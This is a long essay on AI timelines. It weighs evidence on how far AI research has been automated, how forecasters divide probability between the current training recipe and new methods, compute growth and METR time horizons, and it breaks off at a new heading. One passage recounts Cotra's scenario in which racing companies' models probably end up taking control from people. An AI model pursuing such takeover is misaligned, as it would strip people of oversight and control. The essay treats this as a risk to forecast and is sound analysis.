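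By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Near the top of the scale, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

If these percentages were shares of working time, removing people from the 26% would make research only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times faster. Most of a twofold acceleration would have to come from work that people and Claude still do together. The rise from 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than the change in ability behind it, since a task counts only once Claude leads it rather than collaborates on it, and many similar tasks can reach that point within weeks. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That assumes Claude will take the lead on the remaining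 tasks, which presumably include the hardest ones, as easily as it did on the first quarter. A version of Claude also did the grading, and it may share Claude's blind spots about which parts of a task are difficult.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar change. The company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

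By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, Fortune (2026) reports. Use by the heaviest 10% rose from around $1,000 a day at the start of summer to over $7,000 at the end of August, according to Patel. That sevenfold rise is nearly three doublings in about three months. This fits the rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, in which Emberson values use at public prices.

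These figures measure the work that goes into research, not its results. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of running time across all the agents a researcher starts, including any started by other agents. An agent that runs for eight hours adds the same amount to the figure whether it reaches a dead end or makes a discovery. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

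### Why AI research might follow mathematics

Patel argues in his November essay that models will soon do for AI research what they have done for mathematics. Until recently, he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and surpass experts in every field by 2030.

Patel thinks that working through thousands of fairly ordinary ideas would be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics, mainly because the two fields value different things. He argues that mathematicians care about a conjecture largely because the proof might teach them something, and that a new concept such as group theory is worth more to them than the answers to many isolated questions. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better.

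He gives the transformer as an example. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, many researchers already knew that attention, a way for a network to weigh different parts of its input, made training easier to run in parallel and carried information across longer texts. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system with endless patience and knowledge of every neighbouring field might have combined these ideas sooner. But the right ideas are much easier to pick out today than in 2015, when they were mixed in with many that led nowhere.

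Greenblatt also describes how companies could train models to do AI research. A developer can give a model eight chips and reward it for training a small network, about the size of GPT-2, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. A method that makes training 1.5 times faster is clearly progress towards doubling the speed, whereas it is often unclear whether an unfinished proof will work. Separate improvements in machine learning also usually add up.

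Anthropic has run a similar test on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold, so the models are now clearly superhuman at this kind of task. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

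It is less certain that results from small experiments hold at full size. In another Anthropic project, agents investigated how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and those of training on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A company would need more large experiments to find out which small-scale successes carry over, and extra labour speeds up large experiments least.

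### Choosing the questions and changing the model

Toby Ord's objection, that models can prove theorems but show little sign of asking powerful questions, applies to AI research too. Before Hoffmann's team could fit a scaling law, someone had to suspect that loss followed a simple rule and work out which measurements would reveal it. Patel raised this case with Greenblatt because the benefit of such an idea appears only after a long and expensive series of experiments.

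Greenblatt replied that machine learning is shallow compared with mathematics. Anyone can learn what a scaling law is in a few minutes, but the deepest mathematical concepts take much longer. He thinks models mainly lack taste about details, such as which experiment to run and which settings to try. He suggests that RL on chains of reasoning might have given interesting results even with GPT-3 if researchers had got the details right. This is a good point about what held people back, though an idea that is quick to explain can still be hard to think of.

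Anthropic has tested a small part of this ability. It asked models what they would do next at 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had chosen a direction that turned out badly, without showing them the outcome. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The test covered only the next step in a session, which is far easier to choose than a research programme.

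The company replies that progress rarely depends on brilliant ideas and mostly comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never developed good research taste, people could spend nearly all their time choosing directions while Claude did the rest. That would speed up research considerably, but human judgement would still limit the pace.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, also expects acceleration but disagrees about where it leads. He expects models to become superhuman at running large clusters of chips within a few years, because a program can measure training speed or the cost of an answer. He also thinks AI could plausibly automate pretraining research on current types of models, at least the choice of network design and data, within two or three years. But he thinks easier experiments will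 not make models "dramatically different in nature", and he is unsure whether economically valuable superhuman abilities will appear outside mathematics and coding.

So Lambert's forecast for the research itself is quite close to Patel's, but they differ on whether many improvements to the existing kind of model would amount to powerful AI. If the recipe can extend to nearly all cognitive work, given enough efficiency and better tasks, the acceleration Lambert expects would be enough. If it needs something like continual learning first, faster engineering helps only by making new methods easier to test, and someone still has to think of the right one.

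In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), three researchers gave technical reasons why the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge suggested that models might become excellent at everything people turn into a benchmark or training task but never generalise well to real work, though he thinks this is unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a repeating cycle in which a new model amazes people, then starts to seem stupid a month later. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user 100 times more productive, because it has weaker judgement and checks its own work poorly.

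Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said the effect of automated research depends on how far transformers trained with reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip. Huge numbers of automated researchers might perfect a design that is the wrong place to start. They might also notice this, but a research loop that rewards measurable improvements would favour the existing design, since a new one usually performs worse at first.

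Schulman's point has some recent support. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own research. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI's work involves a mixture of analysis, writing and judgement that well-specified tests leave out, though it isn't the same as training models.

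### Which route gets the credit

Suppose that in 2029, a language model trained by imitation and RL discovers a learning algorithm like the brain's. Developers use the algorithm to train a new system from random parameters, without any human text, and that system becomes superintelligent. People who agree on all these events could still disagree about whether to credit the imitation-and-RL route or the brain-like algorithm.

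The new system would train well without human text, but nobody would have found its algorithm in 2029 without a model trained on most of the web. Asking whether the system depends on human text therefore doesn't settle the matter, because the answer is no for its training and yes for the discovery of its method.

The simplest rule is to credit the training method of the first system that reaches a named milestone, and to record separately who or what discovered that method. People already treat human inventors this way, since they don't count the schooling of the transformer's inventors as a stage in training a transformer. Under this rule, the recipe in the story above gets credit for automating AI research, and the brain-like algorithm gets credit for reaching superintelligence.

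Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* classifies most of its scenarios by what drives progress. In "Straight Path", growth in computing power drives progress by itself. In "New Spark", that growth stalls, and automated research keeps progress going at its current pace. In "New Engine", automated research makes progress faster than before. These categories are useful for predicting dates, but both automated-research scenarios could lead to either a better version of the current recipe, imitating human data and then reinforcement learning, or a replacement for it.

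Some cases would remain difficult under any rule. The decisive idea might come from fifty people and a hundred thousand agents, with no clear record of who contributed what. The new system might learn partly from text that language models wrote, so imitation would still be part of its training. Or the automated researchers might replace nearly all of the original recipe through ten thousand small changes, none of which looks like a new method.

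The choice of milestone can change a forecast considerably. Suppose a forecaster thinks that if powerful AI comes soon, there is an 80% chance that the recipe automates AI research first. She also thinks that in half of those cases, the automated researchers will have to replace the recipe to reach superintelligence. If the recipe never reaches superintelligence in the other 20% of cases, her probability for the recipe is 80% when the milestone is automating AI research and 40% when it is superintelligence.

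## How forecasters assign probabilities to the routes

The 80% in that example is the probability that the recipe automates AI research, given that powerful AI comes soon. It is easy to confuse with the probability that the recipe would ever work, or the probability that powerful AI arrives by a certain date, whatever the method. A forecaster can think, without contradiction, that the recipe will probably fail, that powerful AI probably won't arrive by 2031, and that if it does, the recipe will probably have produced it.

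### Why an early arrival favours existing methods

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra argued that the sooner transformative AI comes, the more likely developers are to have built it using something like "human feedback on diverse tasks". By transformative AI she meant AI that sets off an explosion of progress in science and technology. This approach needed very little innovation, and an early arrival would leave developers little time to find a replacement and scale it up.

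Cotra imagines a company training a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex takes in an image of the screen and produces keystrokes. It first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate people using computers, perhaps from recordings of employees' screens and keyboards. The company then uses reinforcement learning to train it on a wide range of tasks, such as software development, forecasting and games, with rewards from human graders, game scores or other models.

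Developers in 2026 use much the same sequence, though programs now supply many of the rewards, and Cotra expected human judgement to be central to them. She simplified the story by having the company train Alex from scratch in one enormous run. She argued that nobody needed to learn how to do anything fundamentally new, so a team with a large enough untrained network, enough computation and the money to hire people to write and grade tasks could have started right away.

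She mainly expected slower progress, with more specialised models that learn over many years from the work they do for users, but she gave transformative AI more than a 5% chance of arriving within ten years. She focused on the quick route because she thought it would probably end in AI systems taking control from people if companies raced ahead with only basic safety measures.

If powerful AI arrives early, forecasters can narrow down more than how it was trained. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a world where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. It predicts that one of the current US front-runners would then build transformative AI, and that better software would drive most of the progress.

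One machine learning researcher told Cotra that her recipe had approximately zero chance of automating scientific research. Research involves having ideas and judging whether they are good, which is hard for people to grade, and a project can run for a very long time before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. RL from human feedback had worked on short, narrow tasks with frequent and accurate rewards, but did much worse when rewards were sparse. Others answered that it is hard to predict which tasks will stay difficult as models grow, and that in some subjects, such as mathematics, checking a result is much easier than finding it. When the transformer was new, someone could have made a similar argument against many things that language models could do five years later. The critic objected that this reply could be used against any claim that a breakthrough is needed.

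The answer about mathematics has held up very well, while projects that take months to show a result are still hard to train on. The critic also accepted Cotra's claim that if her recipe could automate research, it would probably do so within ten years, but used this claim against the recipe. Most machine learning researchers, in the critic's impression, expected human-level AI to take longer than that, so they could hardly believe the recipe would work. This inference is reasonable, and it also means that someone who comes to expect powerful AI within a few years has to consider the recipe more likely to work, or else expect another method to replace it soon.

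### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives the recipe a 40% chance of being enough for powerful AI. If it is enough, she thinks there is a 70% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2031. If it isn't, somebody has to find another method first, and she puts the chance of arrival by 2031 at 15%. These numbers are only an illustration. Out of 100 equally likely futures, they give the following:

| | Arrives by 2031 | Doesn't arrive by 2031 | Total |
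|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe is enough | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Recipe isn't enough | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Total | 37 | 63 | 100 |

Powerful AI arrives by 2031 in 37 of the 100 futures, and the recipe is enough in 28 of those, or 76%. So the forecaster expects the recipe to account for most early arrivals, even though she gives it only a 40% chance of being enough. If 2031 passes without powerful AI, 63 futures remain, and the recipe is enough in 12 of them, so she should lower that chance to 19%.

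Multiplying odds gives the same result. Her odds on the recipe start at 40 to 60, or 0.67 to 1. Arrival by 2031 is 70/15 = 4.7 times as likely if the recipe is enough, so the odds become 0.67 × 4.7 = 3.1 to 1, which is 76%. If arrival by 2031 were equally likely either way, the probability would stay at 40% after an early arrival.

Changing the inputs shows which of them matter most:

| Recipe is enough | Arrival by 2031 if it is | Arrival by 2031 if it isn't | Arrival by 2031 overall | Recipe, given arrival | Recipe, given no arrival |
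|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 15% | 37% | 76% | 19% |
| 70% | 70% | 15% | 54% | 92% | 45% |
| 20% | 70% | 15% | 26% | 54% | 8% |
| 40% | 35% | 15% | 23% | 61% | 34% |
| 40% | 70% | 40% | 52% | 54% | 25% |
| 2% | 70% | 15% | 16% | 9% | 1% |

In the fifth row, the forecaster expects a replacement to come quickly if the recipe fails. This makes an early arrival of powerful AI more likely but lowers the probability that it came from the recipe. The last row is closer to Byrnes's position. He doubts the recipe so much that even an early arrival would probably have come by another route, and Cotra's argument does little to change that.

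Extending the example shows the effect of the date itself. Suppose the chance of arrival by 2028 is 30% if the recipe is enough and 3% if it isn't, and that the chances by 2040 are 95% and 45%. The recipe then accounts for 87% of arrivals by 2028, 69% of those between 2028 and 2031, and 36% of those between 2031 and 2040. The share falls because a recipe that can work will probably have done so by the 2030s, and researchers will have had time to find another route.

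The example leaves out the possibility that the recipe could produce powerful AI but a better method does so first. If that happened in a tenth of the 28 futures, the recipe's share would drop from 76% to 68%.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists four uncertainties that he thinks divide people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who think it is at least 15 years away. Two mostly concern whether the recipe is enough: whether current models lack some crucial ability that is very hard to train, and how much RL on checkable tasks improves other work. The other two mostly concern how soon a working recipe would produce results. AI might need nearly all the skills of an AI company's staff before it could improve itself without people, or only some of them. And limited computation might mean that replacing the whole staff only doubled the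 pace of research. Two people could therefore give the same date even if one doubts the recipe and the other trusts it but expects it to be slow.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Few forecasters have published a probability for the route itself. Ryan Greenblatt is an exception, and his earlier views show how much the chance that language models keep progressing can differ from their share of the chance of AGI soon. In an older comment, Greenblatt described a common view, similar to his own, that progress in language models would more likely than not stall, but that there was about a 25% chance of AGI within roughly six years. Various numbers fit this description. For example, language models might have had a 40% chance of not stalling, with a 55% chance of AGI within six years if they didn't stall and 5% if they did. Then the chance of AGI within six years would be 22% without a stall plus 3%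 with one, so language models would account for 88% of the 25% total.

In 2025, replying to an essay by Byrnes, Greenblatt estimated that, given AGI before 2035, there was about a 65% chance that the key method was basically scaling language models to AGI, or more precisely to full automation of AI research. He explicitly included RL on agent tasks that starts from a language model, so the estimate covers imitation followed by RL, not just pretraining. He guessed about 30% for superintelligence made basically by scaling language models.

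If Greenblatt's 65% and 30% apply under the same condition, which he didn't spell out, something other than scaling would have to produce superintelligence in at least 35 of the 65 cases where language models automate AI research. That is slightly more than half, which fits the idea that automated researchers may replace the method that produced them. Greenblatt was even less sure of the 30% than of the 65%. He said he hadn't thought the 65% through very carefully, but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. That range includes the estimates of nearly everyone except people like Byrnes and those who are sure of the recipe.

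Greenblatt's reasons mainly support expecting gradual progress. He thinks computation will probably be a key driver of progress, so new abilities will first appear when they still require a lot of it. New technologies also usually work badly before they work well. Language models are a plausible route to AGI, and even if they aren't the route, they offer some evidence of how quickly other methods might improve. He stressed that his expectation of gradual progress doesn't depend much on the 65%, because most of these reasons would also apply to a replacement.

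His other estimates suggest he expects that, in the remaining 35%, a replacement for language models would usually emerge over months or years, at a well-funded developer. He gave about a 10% chance to a sudden jump, worth at least two years of progress, before AI fully automates AI research. He gave about 3% to the kind of event Byrnes has in mind, where a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks. The 3% assumes that no larger group gets there first and that governments aren't holding others back.

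He also described how the record had changed his mind about the scenario in which a small team makes the decisive advance out of nowhere. Under that scenario there was no particular reason to expect massive investment in AI beforehand, so he treated the investment as evidence of about 2 to 1 against it. That would lower a probability of 50% to 33%, but a probability of 90% only to 82%, so someone already confident in the scenario needn't have changed their estimate much.

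Greenblatt's later figures concern when AI research might be fully automated. At the start of 2025, he gave about a 25% chance that this would happen by the start of 2029. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that automation within three years now looked about half as likely to him. By April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

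The update came largely from software tasks that would take a person months but are easy to check. A model can write its own tests for such a task and keep fixing its work until it passes, so it can usually recover from mistakes. He found that judgement on less clear-cut matters was improving more slowly, perhaps because it comes mostly from pretraining or from RL in the relevant field.

He did not publish a new estimate for the route, but this evidence should raise the estimate, because the models that surprised him were built with the recipe. As a rough illustration, suppose language models accounted for 65% of his original 15%, or about 10 points, and other methods for the other 5. If the whole rise to 30% came from language models, they would account for about 25 of the 30 points, or more than 80%. The starting share was probably higher than 65%, since that figure was for arrival by 2035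 and Cotra's argument implies a larger share for arrival by 2028. But the recipe should do best on easily checked software, so success there is weaker evidence about its chances with other cognitive work.

Greenblatt's median dates for two milestones are about three and a half years apart. The first is AI that contributes more to AI research than all the people doing it, and the second is AI that outperforms top experts at practically everything they do remotely. Yet he estimates that the median gap between them is only about 1.75 years if AI reaches the first milestone before 2035. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, and these chances add up, which pushes the later median back. He also thinks an early start and a fast finish tend to go together. Automated researchers who wanted to replace the recipe between the two milestones might therefore have less time than the median dates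 suggest.

### Waiting for a method nobody has found

The 15% in the worked example stands for the chance that a replacement arrives by 2031 if the recipe fails, which is very hard to estimate. Scott Alexander offered a simple approach in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He wanted to show that even people who are sure language models can't become AGI shouldn't assume AGI is far away.

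Alexander relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. Here the thing that lasts is the wait for the next big advance. Suppose T years have passed since the last one, and that the present is a random moment in the interval between the last advance and the next. The share of the interval that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the wait still to come is t years, that share is T/(T + t), and it falls below this value exactly when the wait is longer than t. So:

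P(wait longer than t) = T/(T + t)

Setting the formula to 50% gives t = T, so the median remaining wait is as long as the time already passed. Setting it to 75%, for a 25% chance that the wait is over, gives t = T/3. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote, so there is a 25% chance of a comparable advance within three years. His list dates modern deep learning to about 2010, which gives 16/3, or a little over five years. His estimate of a 25% chance within three to five years comes from these two results.

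The answer depends almost entirely on which past advance the next one has to match. All the dates below come from Alexander's own list of landmarks:

| Last comparable advance | Years since (T) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
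| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

Someone who thinks models lack only a way to keep learning might compare the advance still needed to the one in 2024, while someone who thinks neural networks are a mistake would look for a comparable advance before 1967. Alexander argues that the change won't have to be that deep, because the brain is a neural network and even sceptics such as LeCun usually say the field went wrong with the transformer. His argument makes the middle rows the most relevant, but choosing them is a judgement about AI that can't be derived from the formula.

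A different calculation supports the figure for the transformer. If fundamental advances come at random, and once a decade on average, as 80,000 Hours estimates, the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − e^(−0.3) = 26%. But both calculations use the same short history, so they are hardly independent. They also count any advance of the transformer's size, and the next one might greatly improve AI without supplying what powerful AI needs. If only half of such advances would supply it, the 36% chance within five years falls to about 18%.

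The formula's result also depends on when people recognise an advance. Few people in 2018 would have said that the transformer had changed the whole field. An equally important paper might have appeared in 2023 and still look minor, in which case the advance that forecasters are waiting for has already happened.

A discovery also takes time to put into use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. If the delay is two years, an advance must be discovered within three years to arrive by 2031, which lowers the five-year chance from 36% to 25% for an advance like the transformer and from 24% to 16% for one like deep learning. A four-year delay lowers the chances to 10% and 6%. Alexander replies that most of the five years went into building up computation, which the leading companies now have. This is persuasive for a method that runs well on existing chips and can use existing data. A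 system that has to learn for months from its own experience would take longer.

He also considers whether the easy ideas have already been found. He says that in practice, fields attract more researchers as ideas get harder to find, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast and may soon have automated researchers, so he expects the next advance to come sooner than the formula implies.

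In 2025, Byrnes and another writer discussed the same delay. The writer had put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%, and thought even a newly discovered method was extremely unlikely to lead to a working system in seven years. Byrnes agreed that language models wouldn't get there, but considered such confidence about every other approach indefensible. He would have had little objection to a figure below 20%. He thought the right approach might already be at least ten years old. Many little-known methods have been in development for years but attract no attention because they can't yet do anything impressive.

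The writer answered that nobody can say how long the development would take, and gave two examples. Language models went from early versions to those of 2025 in about seven years. Backpropagation, the procedure for working out how each parameter should change, took about four decades to go from an early description to the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. The delay is uncertain, but these examples support Byrnes more than the writer. Since one of the few known examples took only seven years, it is hard to justify a probability below one in a thousand. To get that low, a forecaster would have to assign roughly a 10% chance that the right idea exists or will soon appear, and then only a 1% chance that it develops in time.

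The falling price of computation is another reason to take a replacement seriously. In an online discussion, one forecaster estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime cost around $200,000, and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Researchers can therefore try many learning methods at roughly human scale for the first time. The forecaster gave AGI about a 20% chance within a decade if current progress fizzled out. A sceptic asked why a lifetime was the right comparison, when evolving the brain took vastly more computation. The forecaster gave some weight to both comparisons, but less to evolution because it is such an inefficient search.

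Alexander's numbers reduce the recipe's lead in the worked example. If the chance of arrival by 2031 without the recipe is 24% instead of 15%, the recipe accounts for 66% of arrivals, and if the chance is 36%, it accounts for 57%. Allowing for a two-year delay brings the share back to between 65% and 75%. Alexander's reasoning therefore weakens the link between short timelines and the recipe, but makes short timelines more likely overall.

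He also argues that extrapolating from language models may be the best forecast even if they fail. As long as larger models keep improving, the leading companies have no need to risk a new method. If improvement stops, he expects them to try existing proposals and, after a few months of confusion, resume progress from the same point at the same pace. The history of pretraining and RL offers some support, since developers switched most of their effort to RL once it became the cheaper way to improve a model. But RL started from the same models and needed no new theory, and nobody knows whether a suitable proposal for continual learning already exists.

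### Why the next few years carry so much of the probability

Many forecasts give powerful AI a much higher chance per year of arriving before the early 2030s than in the decade after. They assume that more computation makes an important advance more likely, and computation is growing unusually fast. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, and projects that growth will fall to about 1.4-fold a year once companies can no longer keep raising their spending.

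At 3.55-fold growth a year, computing power increases 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028. If growth then slows to 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 22 years, until 2050. At 1.56-fold a year, the rate implied by 80,000 Hours' estimates for chips, it would take 17 years.

If every tenfold increase in computation adds 15 percentage points to the probability of powerful AI, then 3.55-fold annual growth (0.55 of a tenfold increase on a log scale) adds about 8 points a year. Growth of 1.4-fold a year (0.15 of a tenfold increase) adds about 2 points. The slower growth alone cuts the annual chance by nearly three quarters, even if forecasters are no more pessimistic about what computation can do.

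Nesov's 2025 forecast follows this pattern. He gave about a 30% chance that AGI would come from the remaining hundredfold increase in computation up to around 2030, and another 50% that it would come from a thousandfold increase between 2030 and 2045. Each tenfold increase therefore adds a similar amount, 15 percentage points in the earlier period and about 17 in the later one. The chance per year falls from about 6 points to 3 because he expects computation to grow more slowly after 2030.

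In a later forecast, he put about a 10% chance on AGI arriving in each year from 2027 to 2032, with notably lower chances after that. By then, he thought RLVR could probably teach the deep skills that AGI needs. He also found it plausible that AI revenue would rise enough to make the slowdown in compute growth more gradual. His probabilities fell for later years partly because he expected a lasting ban or pause to become more likely if AGI hadn't arrived by 2035 to 2045.

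A forecaster can give more probability to the early years than to later ones without expecting powerful AI to come from imitating human data and then applying reinforcement learning. Nesov puts most of his probability on unforeseen breakthroughs, or on existing methods working better at larger scale than anyone had reason to expect. He thinks some of these advances are easy to find and will come soon after there is enough computation, while others need new concepts and take people years.

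However, the slowdown affects some routes more than others. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would need so little computation that its chance of discovery should hardly change when the largest training runs stop growing quickly. Suppose such a method has a steady 2% chance of arriving each year, and the recipe has the chances calculated above, 8 points in a year of fast growth and 2 in a year of slow growth. The recipe would then account for about 80% of arrivals in a fast year and about half in a slow one. This is another reason to associate early dates with the recipe, besides the time a new method takes to develop.

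The fast period will end gradually. One comment on *Slowdown After 2028* points out that companies need time to learn how to use larger systems, and that they keep finding better algorithms for a while with the computers they have. If growth in computation slows greatly by 2029, the commenter doesn't expect progress to be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032.

This delay affects what forecasters should conclude if powerful AI hasn't arrived by 2031. In the worked example, the recipe's probability fell to 19% in that case. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's 65% estimate proposed a similar test, saying that if language models haven't automated AI research by 2030 to 2032, forecasters should think it far more likely that a new method is needed. They should update less if the recipe is still improving quickly at that point, and more if computation has grown as planned but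 abilities have levelled off.

### Dividing the possibilities by driver

Convergence Analysis describes seven ways transformative AI could arrive by 2035, distinguished mostly by what drives progress. Besides "Straight Path", "New Spark" and "New Engine", they include "Rising Tide", where a shortage of money or something else limits growth in computation until AI earns enough to pay for more. In "Dual Engine", computation keeps growing and automated research also speeds up progress. The other two depend mainly on a new approach to AI.

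A division by driver gives different percentages from a division by method, even for a forecaster whose views are perfectly consistent. These invented numbers divide 100 early arrivals in both ways:

| Main driver | Recipe | Another method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computation | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Automated AI research | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A new idea from people | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

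This forecaster could correctly say that the recipe accounts for 65% of early arrivals, or that automated research accounts for half, and neither figure can be calculated from the other. A listener who took automated research to be an alternative to the recipe would misunderstand her, because 30 of the 50 arrivals it drives still use imitation followed by RL.

Dividing the routes by driver shows more directly what could delay powerful AI. For growth in computation, Convergence Analysis separates the assumption that computation will remain the main thing models need in order to improve from the assumption that it will grow fast enough. A chip shortage would threaten only the second assumption. For automated research, the date depends on when it starts, how much each round of improvement adds, how long the improvement continues, and how much is still needed. Convergence Analysis thinks it would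 be hard to argue against transformative AI by 2035 if AI systems began to improve their successors directly within the next few years.

Dividing the routes by method is more useful for predicting what the resulting system would be like. A model that learned from human text and tasks with checkable results might still be weak where success is hard to measure, while one that learned from its own experience might have different weaknesses.

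Convergence Analysis doesn't consider any of its scenarios especially likely, but argues that having several plausible ones should strengthen belief in short timelines. This is right if each scenario adds a possibility that the forecaster had overlooked. Seven mutually exclusive scenarios with a 5% chance each total 35%. But splitting one scenario in two doesn't make it more likely, although people tend to give a higher total to a longer list. "Straight Path", "Rising Tide" and "Dual Engine" also all need larger training runs to keep improving models, so a forecaster who gave 5% to each could have to take all 15 points off the total if the improvement stopped.

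## What the record since 2025 says about dates and routes

So far, larger training runs have kept improving models. Forecasters most often measure the pace with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

### How the measure works

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

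P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

According to the forum commenter tdko (2025), METR found that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on tasks 2 hours 17 minutes long and 80% of the time on tasks 25 minutes long. A curve through both points has b = 0.815, where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It predicts 89% success on ten-minute tasks and just over 25% on eight-hour ones.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has even odds on every two-hour task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

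METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can grade them. The people who set the human completion times had not worked on the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. Agents also do much worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

### From a trend to a date

In August 2025, Greenblatt used the measure to estimate when AI would automate AI research. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 400 times GPT-5's 25 minutes, which is 8.6 doublings. He expected a doubling every 170 days, so models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years, or 2029. He then allowed about two years for AI to automate research engineering and another three to 18 months for the rest of AI research, which gives a date of roughly 2032.

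Each choice in such a calculation matters a great deal. The table below starts from the three-hour horizon at 80% success that models reached in April 2026, and shows when they would reach three possible thresholds for automated coding:

| Threshold | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | March 2028 | December 2028 | September 2029 |
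| One year of work | May 2029 | August 2030 | October 2031 |
| Three years of work | December 2029 | April 2031 | September 2032 |

Seven months is about the long-run average doubling time, and forecasters have used the faster rates for recent progress. The dates assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, models would reach the one-year threshold in May 2028, a year earlier.

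Nobody knows which horizon threshold is right. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to automated coding. A model might complete year-long test projects and still be unable to handle the coordination and vague instructions of a real job.

Errors in the human times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves a date by about five months at the fastest rate in the table. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

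The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by 2025, so this unevenness may explain some of the earlier growth but not the rapid growth since. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal intervals. If so, the plot can't show whether going from one week to two is as big an improvement as going from one hour to two.

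Long tasks are also scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but these were soon insufficient to measure new models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

### The reading from November 2026

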